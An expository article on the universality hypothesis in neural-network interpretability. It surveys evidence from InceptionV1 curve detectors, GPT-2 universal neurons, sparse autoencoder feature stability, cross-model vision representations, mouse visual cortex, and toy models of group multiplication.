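# The universality claim of the Circuits thread and the tests of it

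## The claim in "Zoom In" and the evidence it rested on

Universality is the hypothesis that artificial neural networks trained separately, even for different tasks, develop much the same internal parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the hypothesis its current form. The essay appeared that March in Distill, an online machine learning journal, and opened the "Circuits thread", a series of short articles that tried to explain an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. Part of the idea is older and is known as convergent learning.

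### Neurons, features and circuits

The network, InceptionV1, has around 10,000 neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network does its task well. InceptionV1's task is to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into categories. The random starting point is called the seed. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds differ only by chance.

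Ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation, although nobody trained the network to find curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examines one of them at length. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Its activation is highest for a curve at its preferred orientation and weaker for one that is too flat or slightly turned. For a curve more than 45 degrees off, the weighted sum of its inputs is strongly negative, so the activation is zero. Colour and brightness have little effect on the activation.

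A curve at a given orientation is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Here a single neuron represents it. A feature can also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times the activation of one neuron plus 0.6 times that of another. Directions matter because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a high activation does not show which of them is in the picture.

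A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them and carry out a computation. The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simple detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid trace a curve, so at each point along it a simple detector aligned with the tangent excites the full detector. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. Olah and colleagues reported that they could set such weights by hand and get neurons that behaved much like the trained ones.

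### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

"Zoom In" calls all of its claims speculative. It compares them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong statement was worth making even if it might prove wrong. Their sentence on universality doesn't specify, among other things, how close an analogy must be or what share of a network's features must recur. It also covers both features and circuits, which need separate evidence because two networks could compute the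 same features in different ways.

### Four networks that differ only in seed

Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four networks on ImageNet, each from a different seed. All four used a slightly modified AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which apply the same neurons at every position of the image. The networks reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

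Li and colleagues compared neurons in the same layer of two networks by running both networks on the ImageNet validation set and computing the correlation between each pair of neurons' activations. This correlation is the average product of the two activations' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. A value of 1 means the activations have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Li and colleagues then paired the neurons in two ways. Best-match pairing gives each neuron in one network the neuron in the other that correlates with it most, so several neurons can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each neuron a different partner and selects the assignment with the highest total correlation.

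In conv1, the best-match correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The image patches that most excited the two partners looked almost alike at the high end, while neurons at the low end had no real counterpart. Matches were mostly weaker in deeper layers. The share of neurons without any partner above 0.5 was 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, gave similar results, with seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 unchanged.

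For many neurons the two ways of pairing agreed. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might have six neurons for faces and the other five, which would leave one of the six paired with an almost unrelated neuron. They therefore also compared groups of neurons, by fitting a linear map that predicted each neuron of one network from the neurons of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. On average, 4.7 neurons were enough to predict one neuron in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2, with a modest loss of accuracy. From conv3 onwards, even the map without a penalty predicted poorly, for reasons they did not fully understand.

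They concluded that different networks learn the same subspaces but not the same basis vectors. The evidence for the shared subspaces comes mainly from the first two layers.

### Shared subspace, shared basis

A subspace is the range of patterns that a group of neurons can express, and a basis is one particular set of directions spanning it. Suppose that in network A one neuron measures the amount of horizontal edge, h, and another the amount of vertical edge, v. Network B has the neurons b₁ = (h + v)/√2 and b₂ = (v − h)/√2, which are the same two axes turned by 45 degrees. B holds the same information, because h = (b₁ − b₂)/√2 and v = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, so any weighted sum that a later neuron could form in A is also available in B. But if h and v vary independently and by equal amounts, no neuron in A correlates with any neuron in B at more than 1/√2, or about 0.71. With four neurons mixed evenly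 in the same way, the maximum is 0.5, the threshold used for the percentages above. A low best match can therefore mean either that the other network lacks the feature or that it represents the feature along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

The example leaves out the step that turns negative sums into zero. That step acts on each neuron separately, so it gives the neurons' axes a special status that they would not have in a purely linear network. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, showed that nonlinear networks cannot simply undo an arbitrary rotation of their representations, as linear ones can. But the special axes can still differ between networks. In their experiments, networks with different seeds did not converge to a unique basis, even when the networks were very wide, although freezing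 a few early layers in an identical state considerably increased the correlation between bases.

Other researchers have since tested both halves of the 2015 conclusion. On subspaces, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set a stricter standard. Two groups of neurons match only if weighted sums of the activations in each group can reproduce those of every neuron in the other, within a fixed error. They compared networks of the same design, either VGG or ResNet, both common in image recognition, trained from different random seeds. Most convolutional layers had very little that matched, and in deep networks almost nothing did. The procedure is severe because it discards any neuron that misses the tolerance and then tests the rest against the smaller group, so one failure can cause others. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really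 differ that much or the measure is a bad one.

The claim that networks share no common basis, however, looks too strong for vision. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that ResNet20 networks with different seeds align significantly better along their own neurons than along randomly rotated axes, and that the alignment falls gradually as the rotation increases. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the same kind of test on 12 language models. The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small drop occurred in every pair of models, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than either. They note that vision networks come much closer to that optimum. They measured the language models at the residual stream, the running total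 to which each layer adds its output. Elsewhere in a network, operations that act on one unit at a time favour the neuron axes, but the residual stream has no such operation.

### The fur objection and a stricter standard

Olah and colleagues found the earlier work on correlated neurons suggestive but not decisive. A neuron that detects the texture of fur and one that detects the body of a dog could correlate strongly over ImageNet, which contains many dogs, and still represent importantly different features. A sceptic who doubts that neurons stand for anything meaningful could accept every correlation in the 2015 study without changing their mind.

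"Zoom In" instead proposes that researchers characterise several features and show that those features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, they should then find the corresponding features in several layers of each model and show that the same weight structure connects them.

Characterising a feature takes a lot of work, and *Zoom In* lists seven lines of evidence for its curve detectors alone. When a program adjusts an image step by step to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the image comes to show a curve. Artificial drawings of curves excite the neuron when they are near the right orientation, but straight lines and sharp corners do not strongly excite it. Its incoming weights contain a readable method for detecting curves, and the neurons it feeds respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. Similar tests would distinguish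 a fur detector from a dog detector, because a patch of fur with no dog around it should excite only the fur detector.

"Zoom In" offered little evidence for universality and called that evidence "anecdotal". It shows two families of features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in four different networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). High-low frequency detectors respond to a fine-grained pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, as when a sharp object is in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They suspected that the hypothesis was likely true. But both families come from early layers, and the essay does not count the features that failed to recur or compare the weights of even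 one circuit between models.

Later articles in the thread supplied some of the missing evidence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies individual neurons of this type in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. It also examines the weights. In InceptionV1, the inputs to these detectors fall into two groups, one that responds to high frequencies in general and one that responds to low frequencies. Each group excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other. The same two groups appear in the same arrangement in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues had asked for this sort of match in weights, though the article shows it for only one family of features and one step of computation.

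In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) also describe a larger-scale pattern. The first two layers of the original AlexNet are split into two branches that exchange no information. Black-and-white edge filters cluster in one branch and colour detectors in the other. The same division appeared when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on scenes. InceptionV1's first layers have no branches, but the main pattern in the weights between its first two convolutional layers still separates colour from black and white, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places365. These findings concern the earliest layers, where researchers already agreed that edge filters recur.

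The thread contains no such comparison for the curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues had divided their work into three papers, on the behaviour of the neurons, on their circuits and on differences between models. The thread's index at Distill refers to a series of three but does not list the paper comparing models.

### What turns on the answer

Olah and colleagues think circuits research could survive without universality, because features and circuits might still be real and intelligible within each network, but it would become a different kind of research. They compare this to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, where a general science of the cell would hardly be worth having. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after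 another. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these "stop changing every year". Universality might also hold only in part, so that some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that studying low-level circuits by hand makes sense if the results generalise to other models. If every model is different, they argue, the time is better spent on automated methods for monitoring whichever representations matter most.

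*Zoom In* also says that discovering a feature in artificial networks first, and only afterwards in brains, would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors cannot provide this evidence, because neuroscientists already believed that the visual cortex contains them. High-low frequency detectors could, and some neuroscientists had suggested them to the authors as a candidate. A later study of the mouse visual cortex bears on this suggestion.

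### Same in what respect, and across what change?

Two networks can be alike in some respects and not in others. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels, which the curve detectors can illustrate:

| Level | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs | Both give a photograph of a wheel the same label |
| Algorithmic | The same steps of computation | Both assemble curve detectors from simpler detectors along the tangents |
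| Representational | The same information in their activations | In both, some weighted sum of neurons tracks a curve's orientation |
| Implementation | Individual components with the same job | Both have a single neuron for curves at that orientation |

The rotated pair of neurons described earlier agrees at the representational level but differs at the implementation level. Agreement at each level is usually a matter of degree, and agreement at one level does not guarantee it at another. The claim about circuits requires at least algorithmic agreement, which neither a correlation between two neurons nor similar-looking feature images can establish.

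A test also has to vary the seed, the size or architecture of the model, the training data, the task, or the training method. Gurnee and colleagues, whose experiments compare neurons across five seeds, treat a change of seed as the smallest of these changes and use it to estimate how much similarity to expect under larger ones. A feature that fails to recur when only the seed changes is hardly universal, but one that does recur may still depend on the architecture or the data. Li and colleagues changed only the seed. The examples in *Zoom In* span several architectures and datasets, which is closer to what the claim says, although a network trained on Places365 is still sorting photographs into categories.

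## Matching features between trained networks, and with the mouse brain

### Single neurons in GPT-2

In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues applied the mildest test of universality, a change of seed, to the neurons of language models. They used replications of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, with five copies of each model trained from different seeds. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four copies of that model whose activations correlated most with its own.

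The best of nearly 100,000 candidates will correlate to some extent with almost anything, so the search needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it after randomly rotating each layer of the other models, which replaces the layer's neurons with random weighted sums of them. If networks stored features along arbitrary directions, these sums would match as well as the real neurons do. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two results, averaged over the four other models:

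excess(i) = ¼ Σₘ [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j′) ]

Here ρ is the correlation, j runs over the neurons of model m, and j′ runs over its rotated axes.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though it acknowledges that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, which is 1.27% (the paper also gives 1.23%). The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. One suggested explanation, that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, would fit the two GPT-2 models but not Pythia-160M, which has the same width and depth as GPT2-small.

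The few universal neurons are rarely active but sometimes activate very strongly, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. Most have a clear interpretation. The most common are unigram neurons, which respond to one word or part of a word. Alphabet neurons respond to a letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters have one. Position neurons track a token's position in the text. Others respond to grammatical forms or to topics, such as places in Canada.

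Some neurons are easier to understand by their effects. An entropy neuron has large output weights but hardly changes which next token the model ranks highest. Just before predicting, the model divides its running total by the total's spread. The entropy neuron seems to add a large component that the output step ignores, so the division shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one such neuron at increasing values, the uncertainty rose and the ranking stayed mostly the same. They caution that the full mechanism may be more complicated.

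Even under these favourable conditions, 95% to 99% of neurons fell short, so the researchers concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

### Sparse autoencoders as a substitute for neurons

A network that has more features to represent than it has neurons can spread each feature over many neurons, which leaves most neurons polysemantic. Features might then recur between networks even though neurons don't. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover these features. It takes the activations x of one layer and computes z = σ(Wx + b), where W has many more rows than x has entries and σ sets most of the results to zero. The SAE rebuilds the activations as W′z. Training reduces the squared difference between x and W′z while keeping few entries of z active. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z. Each column of W′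 is a direction in the layer's activation space, and together the columns form a dictionary of features. For example, an SAE for the small model Pythia-70m can represent 512 activations with 64 active features from a dictionary of 8,192.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to compare different language models. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired features have the same geometry, for instance whether two features that are close together in one model are also close in the other. Their measures ignore rotations, because each model has its own axes. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, the matched features scored well above random pairings.

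The result is weaker than it sounds. Lan and colleagues kept only pairs of features whose most activating tokens shared a keyword, and they discarded features for punctuation and padding, which raised the scores considerably. The method also requires models that divide text into the same tokens, and each pair of models in the main experiments comes from one family, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their hypothesis is about how features are arranged, and it allows the SAEs of two models to learn different features.

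### SAEs disagree with each other

Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). Later studies mostly count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and their results vary widely.

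Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds and a billion tokens. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the dictionary's features recurred in all three SAEs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active features and to 3% with 256, where it was so low partly because most of the dictionary's features almost never activated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) matched fewer than 4% of features between seeds in three models with one to two billion parameters.

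Training data probably accounts for part of this spread. Borobia and colleagues took their activations from only 1.5 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Even the SAE trained on the fewest tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so an SAE can do well on reconstruction, the usual measure of performance, long before its features settle.

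This makes failures to match across models hard to interpret. If a feature from model A has no match in model B, a second SAE trained on A might not contain it either. Before counting the feature as specific to A, one has to know how often features recur across SAEs trained on A.

Successful matches are doubtful for a different reason, which is that they may come from how the SAEs were trained rather than from similarity between the models. In the pruning study, Borobia and colleagues set some of each model's weights to zero and trained new SAEs on the result. After light pruning, 50% to 80% of features matched between the original model and the pruned one, many times the rate between SAEs trained on the same model with two different seeds. A pruned model can hardly be more similar to the original than the original is to itself. The comparisons between models used seed 0 as their reference,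 so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which may explain much of the agreement. A sensible interpretation also doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions.

### The 2015 pattern again, in part

Li and colleagues concluded in 2015 that networks share subspaces but not the basis vectors within them. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs, but only for a minority of features. In their GPT-2 experiment, most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%.

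The unstable features differ from run to run but lie in much the same region of activation space. A classifier that learned to tell unstable directions from the rest in one SAE did almost as well on another, and the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured those of other runs. But the region takes up about 60% of the space, by a measure of effective dimension, so two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance.

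Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. Removing stable features damaged the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings.

These results therefore only partly resemble those from 2015. Most SAE features recur individually in this experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a single model, so the arbitrary choice of basis comes from the SAE rather than the network.

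A match between features could be accidental if a crowded region happened to contain a direction close enough to pass the threshold. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features are active. With 64 or 128 active features per token, the median correlation between matched features was 0.90, while the second-best candidate correlated at 0.03 or less. The matches in their experiment therefore seem to be genuine.

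### One dictionary for four models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids the need to match features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models of about a billion parameters from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model divides text into tokens differently, so an alignment step cuts the text into stretches that end at the same place for every model. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one set of features. During half of the training, the models jointly determine which features are active for a stretch of text. During the other half, one model picked at random determines this alone, so that the dictionary later works with a single model.

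The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately for each model. A shared feature's activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features matched after separate training. Features computed from one model's activations could also reconstruct another model's activations, explaining about 75% of the variance on average.

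This shows that one set of features can describe four models well, but not that four separate SAEs would have found that set. Training directly rewards agreement by requiring each model's features to rebuild the other three models' activations as well as its own. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. A better sign of common structure is that they could freeze the dictionary, train only a new encoder and decoder to attach further models, and reconstruct the new models' activations almost as well as a separate SAE would, even though the frozen features had not been fitted to those models.

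### What 162 vision models have in common

For vision, Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared far more networks at a coarser level in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 models and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. For each model, they used these activations to compute the similarity between every pair of images, giving a matrix S of values between 0 and 1. They then looked for a matrix W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that W times its transpose is close to S. Each column is a dimension that gives every image a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, and another to red things.

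To score each dimension, they paired the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with those of another, choosing the pairing that maximised the total squared cosine similarity of the image weights. They corrected each pair's value for the agreement that remained after shuffling the images. A dimension's universality is its average corrected value over the other 161 models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recurrence.

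Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of that range, so training produces the agreement. Repeating the factorisation on one model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the best dimensions, at 0.54, are far from literally universal. Because each score is an average, it also doesn't show whether a dimension has a loose counterpart in every model or a close one in only a few.

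The shared dimensions mostly concern kinds of object. Human raters looked at the images with the highest weights on each dimension and judged whether they shared a meaning or an appearance. The raters found no pattern in 78% of the dimensions with low universality, compared with 4% of those with high universality. For 80% of the high-universality dimensions, the images shared a meaning, whether or not they also looked alike. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in a high-level visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74). But universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's own similarity matrix than model-specific ones did, so the part that models don't share is not negligible.

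Mahner and colleagues found no reliable effect of architecture, model size or accuracy, and concluded that no single design choice explains universality. The training task did matter in one comparison of 25 networks, which had the same architecture and training images but different tasks, from removing noise to classifying objects. Average scores for groups of related tasks were only 0.05 to 0.12, with the highest for recognising objects and scenes. The score depends on which other models are in the set, and many of these learned to classify objects, so networks trained for other purposes may score lower simply because the set contains fewer models like them. Even so, the low scores fit poorly with the claim that features recur across tasks.

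### A similar response in the mouse visual cortex

"Zoom In" suggested that high-low frequency detectors, first found in artificial networks, might later be found in a brain. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) has since described cells in mice that look much like them.

The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Overnight they trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, which let them search for images far faster than in a living animal. For each neuron, they generated the image with the highest predicted response, then 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of that maximum. The neuron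 requires the features that stay constant across the 20 images and tolerates changes in the others.

In many neurons, the receptive field (the area of the image that affects the response) had two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any patch cut from a particular texture. The next day, Ding and colleagues showed such images to the living mice and recorded from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction. Images built by the two-part recipe had 86% of the effect of the original varied ones, whereas images made entirely of shifted texture had only 31%. As further support for the division into two parts, blanking out either part of the best image weakened the response.

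The evidence on frequency comes from the model. In an analysis of the generated images, about three quarters of the model neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also gave the model pictures in which striped patterns replaced an object and its background. For 99.1% of the model neurons, the picture that drew the strongest response contained a boundary between object and background, often one where the stripes differed in fineness. They didn't repeat these tests in mice. Neurons in the mice did respond to generated images that contained the difference in frequency, but nobody varied that difference alone while recording from them.

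Ding and colleagues themselves compare the mouse cells to high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may both use such cells to find the edges of objects. The artificial detectors were discovered first, as "Zoom In" called for, but the study was not designed to test the prediction. That is partly an advantage, because a general search for what neurons tolerate had no reason to favour this feature. But it also means that nobody had said beforehand how close the match must be, and the resemblance isn't exact. The mouse cells combine a flexible texture with a fixed pattern, which is not part of the definition of a high-low frequency detector, and their frequency preference is a tendency across the population.

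Similar responses can come from different circuits. Ding and colleagues examined wiring, using a detailed map of the connections in one mouse's visual cortex, and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them input. They did not test whether the inputs to the two-part cells divide into a high-frequency and a low-frequency group, as the inputs to InceptionV1's detectors do.

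## Small networks whose algorithms can be fully worked out

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a vision or language model could learn, so researchers compare such models by how similarly their features respond. Small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks avoid this problem. Once researchers know which algorithm a network uses, they can mathematically derive every feature the algorithm could use, check which of these each network has, and compare the circuits directly. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality this way in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group.

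### One algorithm, different features

Addition modulo n is a simple example of a group. The elements are the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. In general, a group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element (0 in this example) leaves all the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The order of the two elements can matter, as it does in S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

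A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Irreducible representations are those that don't split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a finite list of them. For addition modulo 5, one representation assigns to each number a a rotation by a/5 of a full circle, and another assigns a rotation by 2a/5. The multiplier of a, here 1 or 2, is called the frequency k. Frequencies 3 and 4 give the same rotations in the opposite direction, so they don't count as new representations. The only other irreducible representation is the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every number.

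The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed works for any finite group and has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices. The result, ρ(ab), is the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the score of c. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is the result when c is correct.

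For addition modulo 5, the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/5). With the inputs 2 and 4, it takes these values:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.618 | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1.618 |
| k = 2 | −1.618 | 2 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Both added | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Either frequency gives the correct answer, 1, but the features are different. A network can also use both, which increases the correct answer's lead from 1.38 to 5.

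Chughtai and colleagues used this difference to distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but that the features and circuits each model uses to implement them are partly arbitrary. If one network used k = 1 and another k = 2, they would satisfy weak universality but not strong universality.

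### What changed with the seed

Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed a single network trained on S5, with one layer of 128 neurons between input and output. The network used two of S5's six nontrivial irreducible representations. The sign representation is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The standard representation consists of 4×4 matrices. Seven neurons handled only the sign representation, 119 handled only the standard representation, and two were never active. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard matrix of the answer, the network's loss (its average error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

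They then trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6 and the even rearrangements of five objects. For each group they used two architectures, a plain network with one hidden layer and a transformer (the design behind language models), with four seeds each. For every combination of group and architecture, the representations the networks used accounted on average for at least 93% of the variance in the input and output weights. The answer's matrix accounted for much less of the neurons' activity, between 8% and 17%, but the networks failed without it.

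The representations a network learned, however, varied with the seed. Across 50 networks trained on S5, the sign and standard representations were the most common. A second four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones each appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers consistently used fewer than plain networks, even though they had more parameters. Networks usually learned the sign representation first, but they learned the others in no strict order of dimension. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and contradicts strong universality.

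### Matrices or cosets?

That verdict assumes that the networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the same setup for S5 and S6 and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where multiplication is easy. If x and y are each +1 or −1, their product is 1 − |x − y|, and two neurons that turn negative sums into zero can compute |x − y|.

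Stander and colleagues argued that the networks use cosets for everything else. The 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group within the larger one. Multiplying all of them by one fixed element gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that send 1 to 3.

A neuron can use cosets to test whether the combination of two rearrangements sends 1 to 5. The combination does this if the first rearrangement sends 1 to some number j and the second sends j to 5. The first input adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's sum, depending on where it sends 1. The second adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which number it sends to 5. The two contributions cancel exactly when the numbers are the same. Since a neuron outputs zero for negative sums, a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those cases. If either neuron is active, the combination does not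 send 1 to 5. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of numbers, a network can identify any rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. Most neurons' input contributions were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. When they replaced the neurons' usual response with the absolute value, which lets one neuron test for membership in a coset where two would otherwise be needed, the average loss on S5 fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement, but the coset account can explain why the scores correlate with traces, because the number of cosets that contain both the correct answer and c also correlates with the trace.

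Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how they work together. In all 100 networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained on S5, each neuron used a single irreducible representation and was nearly constant on cosets. The two properties are linked by a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, which the matrices rearrange just as the group's elements rearrange five objects. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs all 25 pairs.

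This helps explain why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 more often than the other one, which is the standard representation multiplied by the sign. The difference had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set for the sign-multiplied representation has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons. Across the representations of S5, networks learned those with smaller sets more often, an order that dimension does not predict.

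Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by trying to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network without checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time a full check takes. The coset explanation alone gave no guarantee for any network. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may underestimate the network's accuracy. But in many of the networks where their own explanation failed, Wu and colleagues found departures from it, such as missing pairs of vectors. The properties of single neurons recurred in every network, but the evidence for a common circuit covers only about half of them.

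### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition led to a similar dispute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on addition modulo 59 can have the same features but different circuits. In both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/59. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and others had found earlier, adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The score for answer c is then cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), the trace formula without the factor of 2.

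In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. This works badly when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The score has the additional factor |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is small for such pairs. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the corresponding factor is 0.31 for k = 1 but 0.81 for k = 2, so a second frequency can make up for the first.

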